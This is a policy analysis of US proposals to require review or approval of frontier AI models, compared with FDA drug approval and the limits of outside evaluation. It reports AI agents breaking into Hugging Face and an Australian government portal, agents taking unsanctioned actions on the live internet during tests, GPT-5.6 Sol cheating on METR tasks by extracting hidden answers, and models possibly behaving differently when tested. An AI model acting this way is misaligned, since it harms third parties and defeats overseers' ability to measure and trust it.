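The verifier would have to do the kind of weighing that OpenAI did alone with Astra, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had passed fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. People harmed by such a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. A failed assessment leads to recommended corrections. The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as a possible emergency only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must do so within 72 hours.

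The Secretary's emergency power works in stages:

- The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting it. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
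- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Formally, the burden lies with the government. In practice, the Secretary, who can appoint the hearing officer, would control the first 45 days, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order existed. After that, the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, a standard that gives an agency considerable discretion. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violating it would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring 10 years in prison.

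The Secretary could also issue an order that restricts a model only for particular users or purposes, or only while specified safeguards are missing. With a model like Astra, the Secretary could bar general sale until the jailbreak protections improved, while letting a small group of vetted testers keep their access. Used this way, the emergency power would begin to resemble a licence with conditions, though only for dangers that the Secretary could describe as present or impending.

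The Secretary would also have to learn of the danger in time. A smaller developer could publish its report on the day of release, and the bill doesn't provide for the government to run its own test beforehand. The verifiers' continuous access partly closes this gap for the largest companies. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, as Anthropic expects, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

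The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause addresses a real problem. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, described the administration's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as "haphazard", and the June executive order set up only a voluntary pre-release review. The bill would also displace closely related state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including New York's RAISE Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

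Senate leaders have been drafting a blocking power of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks between the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Those two points would determine whether the bill created a licence or another emergency power.

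Other proposals would act later still. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, so the order would come after harm had begun.

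### Permission before release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, comes closest to the plans of 2023 and 2024. It would require federal approval before any advanced model reached the public, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN* (2026). Companies would also need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities. Representative Pramila Jayapal has also proposed a framework built on charters.

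Approval would come from a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and development of the most powerful systems would pause until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. If it never finished hiring, the pause would continue indefinitely. The department could also order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A company that broke the law could lose its charter and its technology, and responsible individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

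The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and the importance of the approval process depends on how broad that ban is. Scripps News describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that can plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. If any one of those were enough, the ban might reach models already on sale, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The department would then have few frontier models left to approve.

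Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a milder framework on 7 October that might still amount to pre-approval. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The auditor would hold a veto, within limits set by the standards, if a developer needed a clean audit to release a model. If the developer only had to file the audit, the proposal would be similar to OpenAI's.

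### How the proposals compare

The table sets out the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 by the choices that separate them most clearly.

| Proposal | What comes under review | Who could stop a release | On what grounds | Time limits | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models, and later versions above set thresholds | Nobody outside the developer | None; CAISI recommends changes | Developer may release if CAISI misses the deadline | Policy paper, June 2026 |
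| Anthropic framework | Risk reports, system cards and independent evaluations | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Four listed violations | Reports at least every six months; expedited court review | Policy paper, June 2026 |
| Anthropic draft bill | Developers and their models, through registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours | Private draft, reported in November |
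| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and mitigations | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45-day provisional and 90-day renewable orders | House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | The government, subject to court challenge | Model judged unsafe | Still under negotiation in September | No published text in September |
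| Hawley's S. 2938 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy programme, as a condition of release | Failure to take part | Programme ends after seven years unless renewed | Referred to committee |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Models with high-risk abilities | Nobody; the NSA receives the weights | None; fines for withholding access | Weights due 21 days before release | Introduced in July |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim bill | Models, through an AI Safety Board | The board's role is access | Not a blocking test | 45 days of access | Blocked in the Senate in September |
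| Sanders and Casar bill | Advanced models and the companies that build them | Department of Artificial Intelligence | No approval or no charter | Development pauses until the department is staffed and has rules | In committee in early November |
| Cantwell framework | Models capable of catastrophic harm | Possibly independent auditors | Failure to meet federal safeguards | Audit before release | Framework, October 2026 |

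Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Thune and Cruz will lose their majority, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. But President Trump remains hostile to anything that might hold the industry back, and he can veto a bill.

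The FRONTIER Act has the most visible support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors in early September, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November. But Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

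Very few of the proposals strictly require approval before release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's framework and draft bill, the FRONTIER Act and S. 5061, developers could release their models if the reviewing body did nothing. The Senate leaders' draft would probably work the same way, since it describes a power to block releases, not a requirement for approval. S. 2938 would require developers to undergo evaluation but, according to the available summary, not to pass it. It is unclear whether Cantwell's framework would require approval. Only the Sanders and Casar bill clearly keeps a model off the market until an outside body approves it, and Scripps News thought it unlikely to pass in the Congress that is now ending.

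The next Congress may be more receptive, but its agenda does not yet point towards requiring approval before release. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what final legislation might include. The leading ideas it listed were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules for high-risk models and, for some companies, a kill switch. A developer could comply with all of these and still decide for itself when to release a model.

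## How drug approval works and how far it fits AI models

Advocates of a stricter rule often point to drug approval. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was studying an order requiring developers to prove advanced AI systems safe before release, and compared the idea to drug review. The White House soon softened its position, as Daniel Castro recounts in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

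Hassett's comparison was loose, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's benefits against its risks and does not require companies to prove that it is absolutely safe. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefit to patients justifies them, and it rejects harmless drugs that don't work.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, which contains animal study results, manufacturing details, and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review it. If officials see a serious problem, they can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial from starting. According to the online textbook *Overview of Drug Development*, the company may begin if the 30 days pass without a hold, so it doesn't need explicit approval at this stage.

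In phase 1 trials, researchers look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to patients with the disease, often several hundred. They compare these patients with others who receive a placebo or an existing treatment, according to a Florida Department of Health factsheet. Phase 3 trials involve 300 to 3,000 people and last longer, so they are more likely to expose rare or delayed side effects. According to the FDA's clinical research guide *Step 3*, only about 25 to 30% of drugs in phase 3 move on, so companies are often wrong about drugs they thought promising enough for their largest trials.

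During the trials, the company must tell the agency about new trial plans and serious side effects. Before applying to sell the drug, it normally needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, according to the University of Florida.

The company then files a New Drug Application with all its animal and human data, its analyses, and information on how the drug behaves in the body and how the company manufactures it. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on at least 90% of standard applications within 10 months, according to a glossary hosted by California Courts. If a review takes longer, the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

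When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies and, where possible, ways to fix them. The company can run another trial and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, which states the drug's approved uses, dose and known risks. The company may promote the drug only for the uses on the label, although doctors can prescribe it for others.

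After the drug goes on sale, doctors, insurers and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and FDA staff search health records for patterns. The agency can require further studies, known as phase 4 trials. It can also call for new warnings or take the drug off the market.

### What makes a yes or no possible

Officials can defend these decisions because of four features of drug trials:

- The product is fixed. Patients in the trial take the same molecule that pharmacies will later sell.
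- The company states a use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults.
- The company and the FDA agree on a measurable outcome, called an end point. Sometimes they use a quicker substitute, such as the size of a tumour instead of the patient's survival.
- A comparison group shows what would have happened without the drug.

Testing a drug on many similar patients allows fairly precise conclusions. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, a statistician can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people like them.

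GPT-6 Astra meets these requirements only in part. Its weights are a fixed file, but OpenAI keeps changing the software around them. It has no single stated use, since customers can ask it to write code, explain a diagnosis or look for security flaws. Some outcomes are measurable, such as whether the model can break into a particular browser, but there is no agreed end point for showing that it does not help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison shows how the two models behave in tests, not what happens in the world with and without Astra.

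The four features are easier to find in a product built on a model. A tool that reads chest scans has a stated use and an outcome that doctors can check, and the FDA already reviews AI in medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, concludes that FDA-style review suits such products best. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. Product-level review makes sense for ordinary products, but it would miss the dangers behind most of the bills in Congress, because someone planning a cyberattack would not submit their use of a model for review.

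### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in more detail in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, which the regulator decides whether to use based on the test results. Companies follow the agency's testing rules because they need its approval, and the results give the agency solid grounds for refusing. OpenAI's June blueprint doesn't meet this definition because it would make tests compulsory but give nobody a veto. A licence that required no testing wouldn't meet it either.

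Carpenter and Ezell also explain why drug companies cooperate with the regulator. The newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so a company with several products in development wants the regulator to think well of it. This incentive would probably be at least as strong in AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Astra in September. At that pace, a developer that misled a regulator about one model would need the regulator's approval again within months.

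In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell argued that drug approval works because several conditions hold. Regulators can identify the product and the company responsible for it. Tests can find and measure the risks. Outsiders can see that a company is developing and testing a drug. The industry is small enough to supervise, and doctors and insurers help enforce the rules. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI fitted several of these conditions badly.

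#### Defining the product

The law identifies each new drug by its molecule. Developers and their customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Regulators would have to decide which alterations create a new product. An earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) notes that too broad a definition would give reviewers so many models to inspect that they miss dangerous ones, while too narrow a definition would let dangerous models go unreviewed.

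OpenAI's "dots" agents show that this problem remains. An official who had approved Astra for chat and coding would have had to decide whether the agents were a new product, under whatever rules the law set for changes after approval.

A vague definition also weakens the evidence. FDA staff can pool side-effect reports from thousands of patients because those patients all took the same drug. If a hundred companies each run a modified version of a model, an incident with one version may show little about the others.

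#### Harms without known probabilities

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common enough side effect that doctors know how to detect it, count cases and estimate the chances of recovery. Carpenter's draft compares this with the models that insurers use. In the simplest version, the expected harm over a period is the expected number of harmful events multiplied by their average cost. An insurer needs data on both, and there isn't much on either for catastrophic misuse of AI.

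Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may present a harder problem, because there may be possible harms that no one has thought of. They also warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

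OpenAI's work on Astra has the same weakness. Its test modelled on the Hugging Face attack gave good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to repeat a known failure, but little evidence about failures OpenAI has not imagined. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell raised the possibility that a model might behave well in tests and differently in use.

Testing has improved since 2024 in one respect. Experts have now watched Astra take full control of a hardened operating system, so there is little doubt about its cyber abilities. It is still unknown how likely somebody is to get past the safeguards and use those abilities to cause enormous damage, and counting successful attacks in a laboratory does not supply that probability.

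#### Risks that spread beyond the user

Any harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, usually after getting a doctor's advice, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it. Hugging Face, for instance, was not the customer in the test that led to the July attack. Vaccines and other biological products can also carry risks that pass from person to person, but Carpenter and Ezell note that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs.

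This difference limits what one country can achieve. In the early 1960s, the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The refusal protected most American families even though other countries had already approved the drug. But a refusal by an American AI regulator would not stop people abroad from using a similar foreign model to attack American computers. Carpenter and Ezell therefore argue that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines.

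#### Finding the companies and watching them

Frontier AI fits the conditions better here because only a few companies train the most capable models, and they need very large data centres. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that computing providers could detect unreported training runs. They worried that cheaper training and easy modification would bring in smaller developers, who would find it harder to comply. That worry still applies to models with published weights.

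Regulators would see less of an AI developer's work than the FDA sees of a drug company's. AI developers run most of their tests privately and publish what they choose. Drug companies register their trials, and the FDA gets the results about when the companies do. Regulators watch banks even more closely. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators track hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter.

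Development can also be dangerous. A failed drug sits on a shelf, but thieves can copy an unreleased model's weights, and the July incident happened during a test. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs or for operating large data centres. The Sanders and Casar bill would go at least that far. Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that AI labs would need credentials from the new department to work on "advanced" AI, and that the department's secretary could adjust the definition as the technology changed. The nearest equivalent in drug regulation is the permission to start human trials, but those trials may begin if the FDA does nothing for 30 days, while AI development under the bill would have to wait for the department.

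#### What they would still borrow

Carpenter and Ezell name two main obstacles: rigorous tests and limits on release are hard to enforce, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They consider the second perhaps more important. They do not conclude that approval is impossible, and they expect the conditions to change as regulators learn.

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale but gave it no power to block new ones before they were sold. In 1938, after the poisonous medicine elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, it also required proof of effectiveness. During those decades, scientists were developing the trial methods that the modern system depends on.

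For AI, Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments start with lighter rules and use them to build what they would need to exercise a veto. Registration would show which companies and models exist. Incident reports would help regulators turn vague harms into events they can count, and shared testing methods would make results comparable. Countries could also learn from one another. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States but later moved towards the American standard, although one might have expected countries to compete by lowering their standards.

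They also see the main objection to this plan, which is that regulators learn from harm, and the worst AI harms might be very hard to recover from. Drug law took most of a century to develop, and each scandal, however terrible, was small compared with the catastrophes that AI legislation is meant to prevent. Under their approach, New York's RAISE Act and similar reporting rules are a sensible start, but these rules produce information mainly after something has gone wrong.

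### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

The AI Now Institute argues that the lack of good evidence on AI risk is a reason to require approval rather than postpone it. It draws on the work of the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised its project. In her account, nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Trials are expensive and may show that a drug is useless, but companies run them because they cannot sell the drug without the results. The results also benefit everyone who studies or prescribes that kind of drug.

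Companies' record after approval supports the argument. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. Carpenter's draft mentions later research on drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, which found that more than seven in ten such commitments were late by the end of 2020. Some of the studies were probably hard to finish for other reasons. Still, companies that complete phase 3 trials before approval often fail to finish the studies they promised to do once the drug was on sale.

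This is a strong reason to require tests before release. If OpenAI had needed the results of UK AISI's unfinished agent tests before it could sell Astra, it would have had a clear incentive to give the institute more time and help.

AI developers already produce a great deal of evidence voluntarily, so approval would mainly change what kind they produce. Results would be easier to compare between companies, and developers would find it harder to leave out bad ones. An agency could also ask for evidence of benefits, which the AI Now Institute thinks policymakers have neglected. But the power to refuse approval would not supply scientific methods that do not yet exist, and a stricter legal duty would not have sped up Anthropic's slow biology trials.

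Approval systems can also differ in who runs the tests. Drug companies organise and pay for their own trials, and FDA staff check the data. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework, high-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). That would give officials more control over the tests, but the government would have to build and staff the facilities.

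The evidence an agency demands also changes over time. Kapczynski warned in *Dangerous Times* (2018) that the 21st Century Cures Act urged the FDA to approve drugs on less evidence without giving it significant new tools to make companies collect adequate data later. AI may add to this pressure because it makes promising molecules easier to find but does little to speed up proving that they help patients. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will push for smaller trials or, in some cases, no traditional trials. AI developers would probably ask for the same concessions from the start because they release models so quickly.

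### Delay and the advantage of size

Critics of drug regulation say that regulators' caution also causes deaths. In Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, long-standing opponents of AI licensing give the example of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. By their account, the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. They cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general caused tens of thousands per decade.

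Critics who think drug approval is too slow blame the agency's incentives. The public holds officials responsible when an approved drug causes harm, but people who die waiting for a treatment rarely know that earlier approval could have saved them. An AI regulator would face the same imbalance, and delaying a model might hold back work across the whole economy, including medical research and cyber defence.

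The argument about incentives is convincing, but the estimated death tolls are less so. Thousands of deaths a year from late beta blockers alone would add up to tens of thousands in a decade, which leaves little room for every other delayed drug. The estimates also leave out the deaths and injuries the FDA prevented, as it did with thalidomide. To judge the agency as a whole, one would have to subtract these, and they are just as hard to count. The FDA also errs in the other direction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FDA's Bad Medicine* criticizes both slow approvals and the approval of drugs that turned out to have serious side effects.

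The critics also compare the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models "come and go". Research and trials take up most of the drug timeline, and the FDA's 10-month target for reviewing an application is about 6 to 8% of it. Carpenter and Ezell likewise argue that the main financial costs of approval come from the required experiments, not the agency's decision.

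A 10-month review like the one for drugs would be impractical for AI models because it would use up most or all of a model's time at the frontier. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, a bill with a much shorter timetable. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate them, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model.

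A 60-day review would take up 13 to 20% of a model's 10- to 15-month lifetime. That delay matters, but much less than the comparison with drug development suggests. To get such a short review, the sponsors accepted that unexamined models might go on sale. Their deadline works like the FDA's 30-day check before human trials, after which a company may proceed by default, rather than like the FDA's final decision on selling a drug.

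The other common complaint is that approval protects large companies, which can afford lawyers, compliance staff and a few months without revenue from a new product, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers often cannot. The AI Now Institute is much more supportive of regulation but agrees that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug makers. It also asks whether the AI licensing that Microsoft lobbied for would favour the companies already in the market.

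Legislators can limit the problem by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does by placing its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. An exemption helps competition only as long as small developers cannot build dangerous models, and falling training costs may change that. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because regulators can keep track of them. A government might therefore find a concentrated industry convenient to regulate and lose interest in making it more competitive.

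Castro also argues that models are information products, closer to software or publishing than to medicine, and that the United States has long rejected government approval before publication. Courts would have to decide whether that principle protects a model that can break into a hardened computer, and the model's ability to act makes the comparison with a book fairly weak. Castro's stronger objection is that foreign companies would keep releasing models, including some with public weights, so an approval requirement would burden American companies without making the world much safer. How much this matters depends on how far the foreign models lag behind.

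### How sure a reviewer would need to be

Both sides agree that releasing a dangerous model and refusing a safe one are costly mistakes. A simple calculation shows how a reviewer could weigh them. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, B the benefit of releasing a safe model, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one. If refusal brings neither benefit nor harm, the expected value of release is (1 − p) × B − p × H. That is positive when

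p < B / (B + H).

If B is 1 and H is 99, the limit is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, so a reviewer who thought a model 97% likely to be safe should still refuse it.

A better test can get more models onto the market by giving the reviewer enough evidence to approve them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Without further information, each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the reviewer should refuse them all. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of the safe ones would clear 855 safe models and 5 dangerous ones. A model that passes would then have a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, and the reviewer could approve it. If the test caught only 80% of the dangerous models, that chance would be about 1.2%, and the reviewer should still refuse.

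The limit also depends on whose costs and benefits count. The table keeps to the same invented scale.

| Who decides, and what they count | B | H | Highest acceptable probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all benefits and harms | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A developer that gets the full benefit but bears a tenth of the harm | 1 | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| An official who takes all the blame for harm but gets a tenth of the credit for benefits | 0.1 | 99 | 0.1% |

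The developer in the second row would release models too dangerous for the public, and the official in the third would reject models that the public would be better off having. So critics of the FDA and critics of AI companies can both be right about incentives. Moving the decision from a company to an agency replaces one bias with another, which helps only if the agency's bias does less damage.

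For a drug, B and H usually concern the same patients, and reviewers can estimate both from the same trials. For AI, even the size of H is in dispute. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth $10 billion. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act on dangers of more than $1 billion in damage. With H at $1 billion, the reviewer should approve any model with less than a 91% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and with H at $500 billion the limit falls to 2%. Some people consider human extinction possible and would put H higher still. Carpenter warns in a draft against assigning an infinite loss to one imagined disaster, because the reviewer would then have to refuse every model, whatever its benefits.

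H is also larger if the developer publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw the model if problems appear. A reviewer could reasonably approve a model for sale as an online service but refuse permission to publish its weights.

The benefit is just as uncertain. Opponents of approval count faster diagnoses, new medicines and higher productivity as part of B. The AI Now Institute says that clear evidence of specific benefits is still missing and that companies should have to provide it. The two sides disagree partly because they compare the new model with different things. Refusing Astra would have left OpenAI's customers with Sol, so the benefit lost would have been Astra's improvement over Sol for as long as the refusal lasted.

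H should likewise include only the danger that a new model adds to what is already available. If criminals can download an equally capable foreign model, refusing approval prevents little harm. Ordinary users also lose little, since they can use that model too. The foreign competition Castro describes therefore lowers both H and B, and it favours release only if H falls by a larger proportion than B.

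A legislature could settle some of this in advance by stating which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers would then only have to estimate the probability of danger, and a court could check whether they had applied the standard. If the law told reviewers to approve models that are "safe enough", each would have to choose values for B and H, and two competent reviewers with the same test results could reach opposite decisions.

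## What an outside reviewer can find out about a model

Any such standard requires the reviewer to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous, but the developer holds most of the evidence and can choose what to share. Economists call this information asymmetry. A used-car buyer faces the same problem, because the dealer knows which cars have had accidents and the buyer has to inspect and guess.

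California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, because they hold much of the technical expertise. It lets government bodies check developers' claims, though how well any government can do this depends on what information it can see. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this approach and adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

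### What the developer knows

The record of a training run includes the data, the tasks the model attempted, the rewards it received, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. A reviewer with this record can see when a trait appeared and may find clues to why. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. It was still looking for the cause when it released Astra. A reviewer with only the finished model could have measured the ability but not traced how it developed during training.

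Once staff start using a model, its developer can find problems in the logs that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and added monitoring. An outside reviewer running the old tests would probably have missed the same failures.

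Employees know things that are never logged, such as which results surprised them and which tests they distrust. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees help reviewers find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The developer also chooses what to submit and when. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and had fast access to a copy with visible reasoning on only two of those days. In a commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the developer would also write the report on its own model and decide what to black out. The blueprint's annual audit would check whether the developer followed its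 own framework, but not whether the report was complete.

Outside reviewers also depend on developers to tell them about incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and informed the Australian government of the break-in on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed later that month that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An official deciding whether to approve Astra in the week of its release would have wanted to know about the break-in, whichever model the agent ran on, and would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

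A reporting deadline would help only if it covered events like an agent reading files on a statistics portal. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Its definition covers stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The agent's reading of those files might not fit any of these categories.

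### Levels of access

Reviewers can work with very different amounts of access.

- **Queries only.** The reviewer sends requests to the model as a customer would. This shows whether the safeguards stop particular requests and whether testers can get round them. It shows much less about the model's underlying abilities, because a model that refuses a task may or may not be able to do it.
- **Safeguards off.** The developer supplies a version that rarely refuses, or switches off the filters around it. The reviewer can now see what the model can do and what it attempts when nothing blocks it. If the developer also shares the model's raw reasoning, the reviewer can look for signs of deception, though only those the model writes down. This access doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use or how training shaped it.
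- **Internal logs, checkpoints and weights.** The reviewer can look for past incidents, compare versions from different points in training, test the developer's monitoring and study the model's internal workings. Anything outside the agreed scope stays hidden, as does whatever staff know but haven't recorded.

Testing at the second level can be dangerous. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two while the cyber classifiers meant to filter out misuse were switched off. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A developer can therefore have a legitimate security reason for withholding the access a reviewer most needs, and the reviewer may struggle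 to tell that reason from an excuse. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with such access to protect it in proportion to the possible harm.

### Three scores for one model

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had the second level of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding tools and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

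According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested using the same software.

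METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. That rule gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

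There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown an ability that matters for safety. If a law required extra review for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the others. Its developer would therefore prefer METR's usual rule.

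METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company under review.

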